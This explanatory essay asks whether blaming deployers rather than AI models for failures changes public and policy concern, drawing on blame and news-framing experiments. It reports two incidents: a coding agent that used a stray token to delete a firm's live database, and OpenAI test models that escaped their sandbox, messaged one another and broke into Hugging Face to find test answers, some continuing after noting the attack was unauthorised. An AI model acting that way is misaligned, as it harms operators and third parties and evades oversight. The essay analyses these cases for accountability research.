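# How blaming deployers for AI failures affects public and policy concern about AI risk

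## Two AI failures and the ways of explaining them

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, people can attribute the failure to the AI model (the trained program at the core of the system), the company that trained it, the organisation that deployed it, or the person who gave it instructions. Deployer attribution blames the deploying organisation, for instance for giving the model too much access or ignoring an alarm. Model attribution explains the failure by how the model itself tends to behave. People use this kind of explanation when they call a model "rogue" or "misaligned". A misaligned model tends to pursue ends or use means that its developer or user did not want.

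Blaming deployers could raise or lower public concern. People who think bad management caused the harm may conclude that the models are safe and the failure was routine. But they may also get angry at the careless company, and that anger may build support for rules. These rules come in two kinds. Deployment oversight governs how organisations use AI, through permissions, monitoring, liability and incident reports. Model oversight governs how developers build and test models before anyone uses them. An explanation that strengthens the case for one could weaken the case for the other.

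The facts of two AI incidents from 2026 fit competing explanations. One happened at a small software company, the other inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

### Developers, deployers and users

A developer trains an AI model. A deployer puts the model to work in some setting and chooses its permissions, safeguards and supervision. A user gives the deployed system its instructions. One organisation can hold several of these roles. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Mia Hoffmann's 2025 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT, while the people who type into it are the users. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is still the developer, but the insurer is the deployer and its customers are the users.

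### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Anysphere's coding tool, Cursor, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor works as an agent, which means the model plans steps and carries them out through other software without waiting for a person to type each command.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test area separate from live data, when it encountered a login credential that did not match. It found a token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live customer database and the backups, and the deletion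 took nine seconds. On Saturday, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, matches Crane's account on the main events. Abdelwahab adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since closed that gap. The two accounts differ on the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers and that nothing had warned him of this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which to pick.

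Some reporters mixed up the firms. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor. Leib (2026) attributed Cursor to Railway in an ABC News story, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A reader of either story could easily have blamed the wrong company.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of some of its models' hacking ability when the models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from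 start to finish on their own.

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer in this case. *Incident 1604* in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit catalogue of AI harms, lists the company in both roles. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the dates of the warnings and the shutdown.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. The runs went on. |
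| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, investigators found signs of an intruder with administrator rights on an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added protections. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
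| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It linked its own models to the intrusion and began stopping the tests. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reported the model family shut down by 23 July and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had found still running. |

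Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, count 64 days from the first sighting to the last shutdown. Part of the delay came from poor communication inside the company. Another team had noticed the messages between agents in May, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know their significance. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it conceded fault by writing "should have" instead.

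For five days in July, the public knew about an attack but could not link it to a company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) could attribute the intrusion only to "an autonomous AI agent system", which left only the AI to blame.

### Four explanations of each incident

The case for blaming the model at PocketOS is that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane wrote that it acted "entirely on its own initiative". *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, similarly cites the agent's "autonomous decision". When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. That list is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model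 composes such an answer after the event, and the answer need not match whatever led to the deletion.

Blaming the model can also mean two different things. An agent has made a mistake if it wrongly guesses that a deletion will affect only test data, but it is misaligned if it recognises a limit and crosses it to finish a task. The automatic classification in *Incident 1469*, the AI Incident Database's entry for PocketOS, blames the model in the first sense, listing the AI as the main cause and a lack of capability or robustness as the type of risk.

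The OpenAI case better supports a charge of misalignment, a word OpenAI itself used. In its records, some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then carried on, though others refused to take part. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) used a stronger term, reporting that a model "went rogue".

The failure can also be blamed on the model's developer. OpenAI found that its training may have taught the models some of the behaviour that later did the damage. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original, copied it, and received a high reward. Such attempts became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training reinforced them. In this explanation, the models did what their training had encouraged, and the people who designed and checked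 the training are at fault.

In the PocketOS case, the developer's share of the blame is harder to determine. Crane stressed that he had paid for Anthropic's flagship model, so no vendor could tell him to buy a better one, but he put off the question of the model's responsibility. He instead criticized Anysphere, which had advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Anysphere is hard to classify as either a developer or a deployer. The AI Incident Database lists it as a developer, alongside Anthropic, but it also did a deployer's job when it built another company's model into a product and chose some of the safeguards.

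PocketOS was also a deployer, and its choices are open to criticism. It left a powerful key where the agent could read it and relied on backups stored with the original data, and no person had to approve a destructive step. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* traces the loss in part to a decision to give the agent access to production code. By Crane's account, he had put the agent to work in a test area and did not know what the key gave access to, which makes that charge less clear-cut. Still, his summary lists "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", and nothing that his own company did. In a statement that Leib quoted, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, instead described both a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token and an old Railway interface that lacked the usual delay.

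OpenAI's own figures support the deployer explanation of its incident. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement on 21 July that it ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The company also left the test outside the monitoring that covered much of its other work. It later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in public, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is a fairly direct comparison, and it shows how much depends on the arrangements around a model. OpenAI also estimated that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this estimate deserves some caution because it describes the monitoring system of late August, not the one available in early July.

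The last explanation blames the user. At PocketOS the user was whoever gave Cursor its task, and the firm is so small that blaming the user is almost the same as blaming the deployer. Crane says the task was routine, so there is little to criticise in the instruction itself. At OpenAI the users were the staff who set the test. They had told the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. However, they had also, without meaning to, given persistent agents tasks that may have been impossible to finish in an acceptable way. On 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages to one another.

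### Several causes at once

These explanations are compatible, and Hoffmann's study supports that point with a wider set of cases. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm, drawing on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database that CSET researchers had examined, and then checked the list against a random set of 200 cases.

Three of the mechanisms involve an intention to harm. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose. In misuse, a user uses a system for a purpose its developer did not intend. In attacks on AI systems, an outsider interferes with a system. The remaining mechanisms are unintentional. AI failures include errors, malfunctions and biased output. Failures of human oversight occur when the people supervising a system miss a problem or do not overrule the system. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does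 damage in the setting where it is deployed.

Hoffmann notes that several mechanisms can act together, as in one of the study's cases. A testing company used voice-recognition software to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they still agreed for more than half of the flagged tests. The software was plainly faulty, and the reviewers who should have noticed its errors passed them on. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

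The PocketOS incident combines at least three of the mechanisms. The agent made an error, and nobody was in a position to stop it. The setting also made the error more damaging, because Railway had built its interface on the assumption that engineers and scripts would issue commands for a known purpose. Abdelwahab acknowledged that agents were stretching that assumption. A key with narrower permissions, a 48-hour delay or a request for approval might each have prevented the loss, and so might a more careful model.

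The OpenAI incident involves an AI failure and a failure of oversight, but "AI failure" is a loose label for it. In Hoffmann's scheme, the term covers both a miscalculated benefit payment and models that competently pursue something their developer did not want. Grouping these together matters for concern about AI risk, because they suggest very different things about what a more capable model would do. The database also can't show how often each mechanism occurs, because it relies on journalism, which overreports striking cases and probably underreports dull ones.

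### Causal stories

When a harm has several causes, people can choose which one to stress, and their choice has political consequences. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, a reprint of a 1989 article), the political scientist Deborah Stone studied how they do this. Stone uses "causal story" to mean an account of a harm that identifies who or what caused it and therefore who should fix it. She sorted these stories by whether someone guided the action and whether someone intended the result.

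In a story of accident, no one acts on purpose or intends the harm. The textbook section *Developing Causal Stories* gives fires, hurricanes and floods as examples. In a story of intention, people act on purpose and intend the harm, as when a company knowingly chooses profit over pollution control. In a story of inadvertence, people act on purpose but cause harm they did not intend, through carelessness or ignorance of side effects. In a story of mechanical cause, someone intends the result, but it comes about through a thing or person that exercises no will of its own, such as a machine that carries out its design.

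Calling an AI "rogue" mostly presents its behaviour as an accident. Stone classed machines that run amok as accidental causes, along with earthquakes and the weather. An accident may frighten people, but it gives them nobody to hold responsible. The same behaviour becomes a mechanical cause when someone argues that the model carried out what humans had built into it. Nguyen and colleagues come close to this argument when they describe model outputs as the result of human processes and decisions.

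The developer and deployer explanations are usually stories of inadvertence. Neither Anthropic nor PocketOS intended Claude to delete PocketOS's database, for example. But such a story can shift towards intention as evidence of earlier warnings accumulates. Nobody at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face, but the staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew that something irregular was going on, and the AI Incident Database lists a *New York Times* report that executives had ignored two employees' security warnings months before. A user explanation can be a story of inadvertence, if the user gave a careless instruction, or of intention, if the user deliberately misused the system, though neither incident involved misuse.

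On 26 August, the day OpenAI released its report, journalists told different stories from the same documents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasized the AI in its headline, while *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) led with the company's inaction.

### Three meanings of concern

"Concern about AI" can mean worry about the technology, anger at a responsible party, or support for a policy. These often rise together, but not always, as Crane's case shows. In his first post he was "appalled" by Railway's response and told its customers to reconsider using the company. His anger eased within days, and after the recovery he praised its chief executive for stepping in quickly. He seems to have stayed enthusiastic about AI throughout, telling ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish" and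 would go on using it every day. Yet in the same interview he said he did not think people fully understood the risks, and his post had asked the industry for five changes, including tokens with narrower permissions and confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, reacted differently. He called the intrusion "very weird and unprecedented", but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that he also saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He was struck by what the technology had done and showed little anger at OpenAI. In response, he called for wider access to AI for defenders rather than restrictions on it.

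People who want new rules also differ in how much they worry about AI and how much they blame the company. Covino and colleagues regard the incident as a warning about AI systems that developers struggle to control, and they want companies to report on the models they use internally. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were beyond control, and they want investigators to pursue the company's decisions, as several state attorneys general have begun to do. Both positions lead to more oversight of OpenAI, the first out of worry and the second out of blame. A poll limited to whether AI frightens people would put the two groups far apart and would not capture any of Crane's five demands.

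## Whom people blame when an AI system fails

Researchers who study blame usually give people a short, invented account of a failure and ask how much each party is at fault. They can then vary one detail, such as who chose the harmful act, and see how the answers change. The important question for deployer attribution is whether blaming a person or a company reduces blame on the AI. If it does, a story about bad management could make the model look harmless. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they pair the AI with different parties: a user, a driver, a judge or the company that built the system.

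### The AI, its user and its developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with about 690 British and American adults. In most versions, participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, at a cost of millions of dollars. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. Each party was rated separately, so a higher rating for one did not require a lower rating for another.

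In the first experiment, 50 participants judged a scenario in which a user called Henry Brown asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack a bank. On average, they rated the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45. For causing the loss, the AI scored 80 and Brown 42. Their written reasons mentioned intent and foresight most often (26%), followed by autonomy (20%) and norm-breaking (18%).

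The second experiment, with 159 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Brown explicitly ordered it to break into the bank, participants blamed him far more than the AI (87 against 47). They also saw him as the main cause, although the AI had carried out the theft. When he set only the goal and the AI chose the method, participants blamed the AI more than Brown (74 against 50).

In a third version, Brown told the AI about his political projects and that he wanted to fund a campaign. The AI then began to seek power, reasoned that money would increase its influence, and hacked the bank for its own ends. This is much worse misalignment than choosing a bad method, but participants blamed the AI no more for it (73). They still gave Brown a blame rating of 49, although he had done little more than talk to the AI. People may well find a power-seeking AI more frightening, but Carro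 and Lagnado did not ask about fear.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Comparing it with the second experiment shows how people judge a human and an AI for the same act.

| Part played in the story | Blame when a human played it | Blame when an AI played it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order | 87 | 47 |
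| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack and did it | 94 | 74 |

The human scored 20 to 40 points higher in every row, even though the story called the AI "rogue" when it ordered the hacking. Carro and Lagnado suspect autonomy explains the gap, because people assume a person can refuse an order, while an AI that follows one is only a tool. They did not measure that assumption directly. The swapped stories are also stranger than the originals, since few readers will have heard of an AI telling someone to rob a bank.

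The fourth experiment added the developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose the method, the developer had not done enough safety testing, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping. Participants who read the second version blamed the developer most (82), then the AI (68), and Brown least (36).

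Brown's blame had been 50 when the story did not include a developer. Including one seems to have cut it by about 13 points, while the AI's blame fell by only 5, which could easily be chance. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, his blame stayed at about 87 whether or not the story included a developer.

There are several reasons to treat the 13-point drop in Brown's blame with caution. The story described the developer as negligent, rather than only mentioning it. It also left out a passage on Brown's campaign plans that the earlier version had included. In the first experiment, which also lacked that passage, his blame was 45, so the real effect may be nearer 9 points. The two groups came from separate experiments, and the second group was almost nine years older on average. The drop was barely statistically significant, and a direct test did not find that Brown's blame had fallen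 more than the AI's.

It is clearer that participants could blame a careless company and the AI heavily at the same time, which counts somewhat against the idea that corporate fault makes a model look safe. They were also lenient about Brown's absence, which resembles a deployer's failure to supervise. But Brown was a private user who had gone shopping, and people might judge a company more harshly for the same neglect because it has a duty to its customers.

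In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and Brown's at 28. The PocketOS deletion similarly involved a model, Claude, and a tool around it, Cursor. Describing a failure in more technical detail may therefore reduce the blame people place on the human who started it, although this comparison has the same weaknesses as the one with the developer.

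### When a person shares control

Research on cars gives more support to the idea that human error reduces the blame a machine receives. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in.

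When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 people, a mistake added 64 points to a driver's score on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility. When both made mistakes, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine. The machine's score also depended on the other driver, even though the machine behaved the same way in each case. It scored 68 when both drivers were machines, 57 with a human as backup, and 53 as the backup for a human.

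A second study, with 382 people, used a fully automated car for comparison and found larger drops, from 75.6 to 59.5 and 48.5. The gap in blame between human and machine was less stable, shrinking to under 4 points in a study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and to 2.6 points in the largest study, with 2,000 people. The human received more blame each time, but the size of the difference depends on the scenario.

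Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars when there is also a human to blame. They pointed to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which a rumour quickly spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Further investigation found no evidence for it. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, warned in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, "and thus car manufacturers".

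Awad and colleagues combined the ratings of the car and of the company that made it into a single "industry" score, so their main figures cannot show whether the driver's mistake cleared the car, the company or both. In later car studies from 2021 and 2025, cited by Carro and Lagnado, people blamed the human less than the automated system.

Ethicists and legal scholars have worried that officials could follow an algorithm's advice and shift the blame for mistakes onto it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this on two samples of Americans, with 923 and 1,842 people. Everyone read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either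 followed or rejected it.

Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 9% more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 6% more. These effects were small, and neither appeared in a later experiment with a third sample. Participants did blame the algorithm when its advice was wrong, but they did not blame the judge less. In the third sample, participants who thought the judge had handed over a duty to the algorithm blamed the judge more, which is some evidence of why following the algorithm did not reduce blame.

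Ozer and colleagues found no trade-off between blaming the algorithm and blaming the person, while Awad and colleagues found one between blaming the driver and blaming the car. This may be because a driver and a car do the same job at the same moment, so a mistake by one can seem to fully explain the crash, whereas a judge's duty to think and a developer's duty to test are separate from the AI's task. If so, the effect of blaming deployers would depend on what they did wrong. An engineer who ignored an alarm during an intrusion is much like the backup driver. A company that gave an agent too much access weeks earlier is more like the developer in the bank story, whose negligence left most of the AI's blame in place. None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of fault, so this explanation is a guess.

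### Describing an AI as if it were a person

News reports often say that an AI "decided" or "went rogue". Critics worry that such language shifts blame from the people behind an AI to the AI itself. Some evidence supports this worry. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study in which Minjoo Joo found that people who perceived a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human agent less accountable.

But changing the language may not be enough to change that perception. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording on Americans with no computer science background. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Half read a version with anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms. They read, for example, that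 nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version had "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer", and the AI itself by their responsibility for harm in six short scenarios. The wording had no detectable effect on the rankings. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For all three parties, they found moderate evidence that the wording had no effect, with the results about 6.4 to 7.3 times more likely under that hypothesis than if it had one.

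Another 97 of the 815 people in the analysis instead read alarming articles about AI, including one on models that used blackmail in tests. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less. Yet the evidence favoured little or no change in how they ranked the user and the developer or deployer, and it was inconclusive for the AI. Worry about AI can evidently rise without much change in whom people hold responsible.

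Hou and colleagues changed the wording of the background reading but not of the harm scenarios, so they did not test the effect of describing a specific failure as "the AI decided to delete the database" instead of "the company's software deleted the database". Such wording might have more effect, because it directly describes the act people are judging. A single reading session also cannot show the effect of years of headlines.

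Before reading, participants on average ranked the user first, the developer or deployer second and the AI last. But many of the scenarios involved someone who had used an AI's answer without checking it, such as a student with a wrong homework answer, so the user was an obvious choice. The roles are also unclear in some scenarios. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives false information about allergies and a customer nearly dies. The restaurant is the deployer, but a participant could also count it as the "user", and the option for deployers also included the developer. A high ranking for either option therefore does not show how much people blamed the restaurant.

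### What people may mean when they blame an AI

People may blame an AI without excusing the humans around it. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in *PNAS*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that such blame can help investigators find out what went wrong. They accept that an AI cannot be morally responsible, since it lacks moral understanding and cannot make amends. But they object to treating every complaint about AI as scapegoating, which means shifting blame onto a weaker target to protect a more powerful one, and they sort the complaints into three kinds.

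The first kind is ignorance, where people blame the AI because they do not understand how it works. They might say "the system just did it". Killoran and Park take this as a sign that the designers or deployers failed to explain the system. The second kind is diminished control, where people feel that the AI overruled them or left them unable to step in. This suggests that an institution gave too much authority to automation and should restore human oversight. The third is condemnation, where people think the outcome crossed a moral line, for instance by putting lives at risk. Here Killoran and Park want institutions to examine the norms that govern the system's use as well as its technical faults.

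The main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of dead patients allege that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, to deny care that doctors had approved. They say that UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision, with the algorithm only as a guide. The families blame the deployer for knowingly using a bad tool. Blaming a deployer in this way does not suggest that the AI was safe and, if anything, depends on the AI being faulty.

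The three kinds also help explain the PocketOS case. Jer Crane's complaint that nothing had warned him about the token's powers fits ignorance, although he aimed it at Railway rather than the AI. His call for confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete alone fits diminished control. So one angry customer can express more than one kind of blame, and each kind points to a different remedy.

Killoran and Park drew on earlier research for their categories but did not collect new data to test them. Blame may also be a less reliable signal than they hope. In the car experiments, the machine behaved identically whether its partner was a human or another machine, yet the blame it received differed by 11 to 15 points. An investigator who relied on public blame would have found the car less at fault simply because a human had also made a mistake. Public blame can suggest where to look, but it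 is weak evidence of how much each part of a system contributed to the harm.

### Who should act, and who is most responsible

Surveys on responsibility often ask who should address future harms, and people can answer that differently from a question about who is at fault. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025. Each participant considered a scenario about a fictional chatbot and then wrote down who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Participants could name several parties, and 29.5% wanted a joint effort. In total, 48.9% named government or regulators and 46.7% named AI corporations, but only 11.6% named end users and 7.1% the general public.

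One participant's reason for choosing the corporations was "They built it." Others wanted regulators to make those corporations act, but they did not necessarily blame the government for the harm. A person can think that a company caused a problem and that only the state is strong enough to correct it.

Li and colleagues did not report a separate category for deployers, such as hospitals or law firms. The scenarios may have made deployers easy to overlook, since most cast the participant as someone using the chatbot directly. When participants had to imagine what could go wrong, 26.7% mentioned hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. Few mentioned problems in how companies collect data or release their systems, which are harder to notice because those decisions are made long before a failure appears on the screen.

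The sample was also unusual, because 93% of participants already used generative AI and most had a good opinion of it. Their willingness to hold parties other than the user responsible may not be typical. Li and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which American adults assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

In August 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain a question much closer to the OpenAI case. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests, it asked who bears the most responsibility for such incidents.

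| Most responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

The company was the most common answer in every age group, chosen by 55% to 58%. Among people over 65, 21% blamed individual researchers or engineers, compared with 10–14% in the younger groups. The answers YouGov published add up to 99%, so the poll probably didn't offer the option of blaming the AI itself. Its results therefore can't be used to show that the public rejected that explanation.

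On prevention, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of AI testing. Independent audits before deployment were supported by 42%, and self-regulation and voluntary codes by 24%. Blame for the company and support for outside rules were both common in the same public, but it would take an experiment to establish whether one led to the other.

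The 56% also cannot be used to measure deployer blame, because the option combined two roles in the phrase "built and deployed". OpenAI did both, so respondents could have picked that option either because they thought the company had trained a dangerous model or because they thought it had supervised an ordinary model badly.

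## Whether the explanation changes the remedy people want

To test whether blame leads to support for rules, researchers have to give people different explanations of a similar harm and then ask what should be done about it. They have done this for poverty, road deaths and mass shootings. Most studies of AI have measured only blame or only policy opinions.

### Episodic and thematic news

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic news, which reports a single case such as one family or one crime, from thematic news, which describes a general condition using trends, statistics and background. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) illustrates the difference with two newspaper articles on American health care. One is about Reuben Robinson, a 22-year-old who had no insurance until his wife learned that the family qualified for a public programme.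 The other is about falling insurance coverage and rising costs in New Hampshire's health system. Readers of the first article could conclude that Robinson needed better information, while the second makes the problem look like one for the state to solve.

In experiments on issues such as poverty and crime, Iyengar found that people who saw thematic news tended to hold society or the government responsible, while those who saw episodic news, which focuses on single cases, tended to hold individuals responsible. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) argued that television relies so heavily on single cases that viewers hold private actors responsible and overlook what political leaders did or failed to do.

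This finding seems to support the worry that blaming deployers reduces demand for rules, because a deployer is usually a private actor. A viewer who hears that one firm left a powerful key in the wrong file may never wonder whether a law should have prevented it. But stories about single cases and stories about patterns can each blame either the model or the deployer, as these invented headlines show.

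| | One case | A pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Blames the deployer** | Software firm left its master key where an AI agent could find it | Companies routinely give AI agents more access than they need |
| **Blames the model** | Rogue AI agent wipes firm's database | AI agents often break rules to finish their tasks |

If Iyengar is right, both headlines in the first column should weaken demand for government action, even the one about a rogue agent. That demand could then depend more on whether a story describes a pattern than on whom it blames.

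The evidence for this theory has gaps. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, point out that some of Iyengar's results were not statistically significant. He also never tested the whole sequence, in which the news changes whom people hold responsible, which then changes the policy they want. He had studied the second step separately in *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), which linked people's opinions on poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism to their views on who caused each problem and who should solve it. But people may also choose whom to blame to suit a policy they already favour.

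Springer and Harwood tested the full sequence on 197 American students. Most of them read an article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the public pension programme. One version relied on statistics. Two others featured a retiring man who supported abolition, either a 73-year-old chief executive or a 65-year-old with memory problems. Students who read about one of the men agreed with abolition more than those who read the statistics. The article about the chief executive also seemed to work as Iyengar had proposed, because it strengthened the belief that individuals are responsible for their own retirement, and students with that belief thought less of Social Security. The article about the other man had no such effect. The students considered the two men equally typical of older people, so it is unclear why only one of the articles worked this way.

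### Reports of pedestrian deaths

Road crashes are a closer parallel to AI failures because they involve a machine, a person in charge of it and a setting that can make mistakes more or less deadly. In 2019, Tara Goddard and colleagues published an experiment in which 999 people each read one of three accounts of a car hitting a pedestrian. The first resembled ordinary local news. It used the word "accident" and mentioned the pedestrian's dark clothing, according to Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes*. The second used "crash" and made the driver the subject of the sentences. The third added crash statistics and a description of the road.

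*Research* (Hannigan, 2021), an article for Rutgers University, reports that people who read the ordinary version tended to blame the pedestrian, while people who read the driver version were much less likely to. The third version shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road, and its readers were more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to street design.

Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany. Participants divided responsibility for the death, said which penalties would be suitable if a court convicted the driver, and rated several safety measures.

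| | Ordinary report | Driver as subject | Driver as subject, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility assigned to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility assigned to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility assigned to other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support a campaign on walking safely | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
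| Support more police checks on drivers | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Making the driver the subject shifted four to five points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver, but it did not significantly change support for any of the safety measures. With the added context, support rose for police checks, which are aimed at drivers, and fell for the walking campaign, which is aimed at pedestrians. This fits the idea that people favor remedies aimed at whoever they blame.

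However, support for policy measures rose much less than support for punishment. Support for taking away the driver's licence rose by 19 points between the first and third versions, while support for police checks rose by less than 6. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola conclude that context increased support for structural measures, but the rise for street design was not statistically significant. The group that read the third version happened to include more Green voters and fewer supporters of the far-right AfD, which may explain some of the difference.

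The third version also added that drivers often broke the speed limit on that street, that the site had no pedestrian crossing, and that five pedestrians had died in the city that year. It left out the claim that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, criticise research that treats such changes in content as mere differences in presentation. They want researchers to distinguish between giving people the same information in different words and giving them different information. A review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describes framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different things. Someone who learns that drivers often speed on a street has a good reason to want more police checks there.

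These results suggest that changing a headline from "AI agent deletes database" to "company's agent deletes database" would increase blame for the company and the wish to punish it, but would do little to increase support for new rules. Support for deployment oversight would be more likely to grow if the report also included how many companies give agents such access and which safeguards they lack. The experiments offer little guidance on model oversight, because von Schneidemesser and Caviola did not ask about its equivalent for cars, rules for car design.

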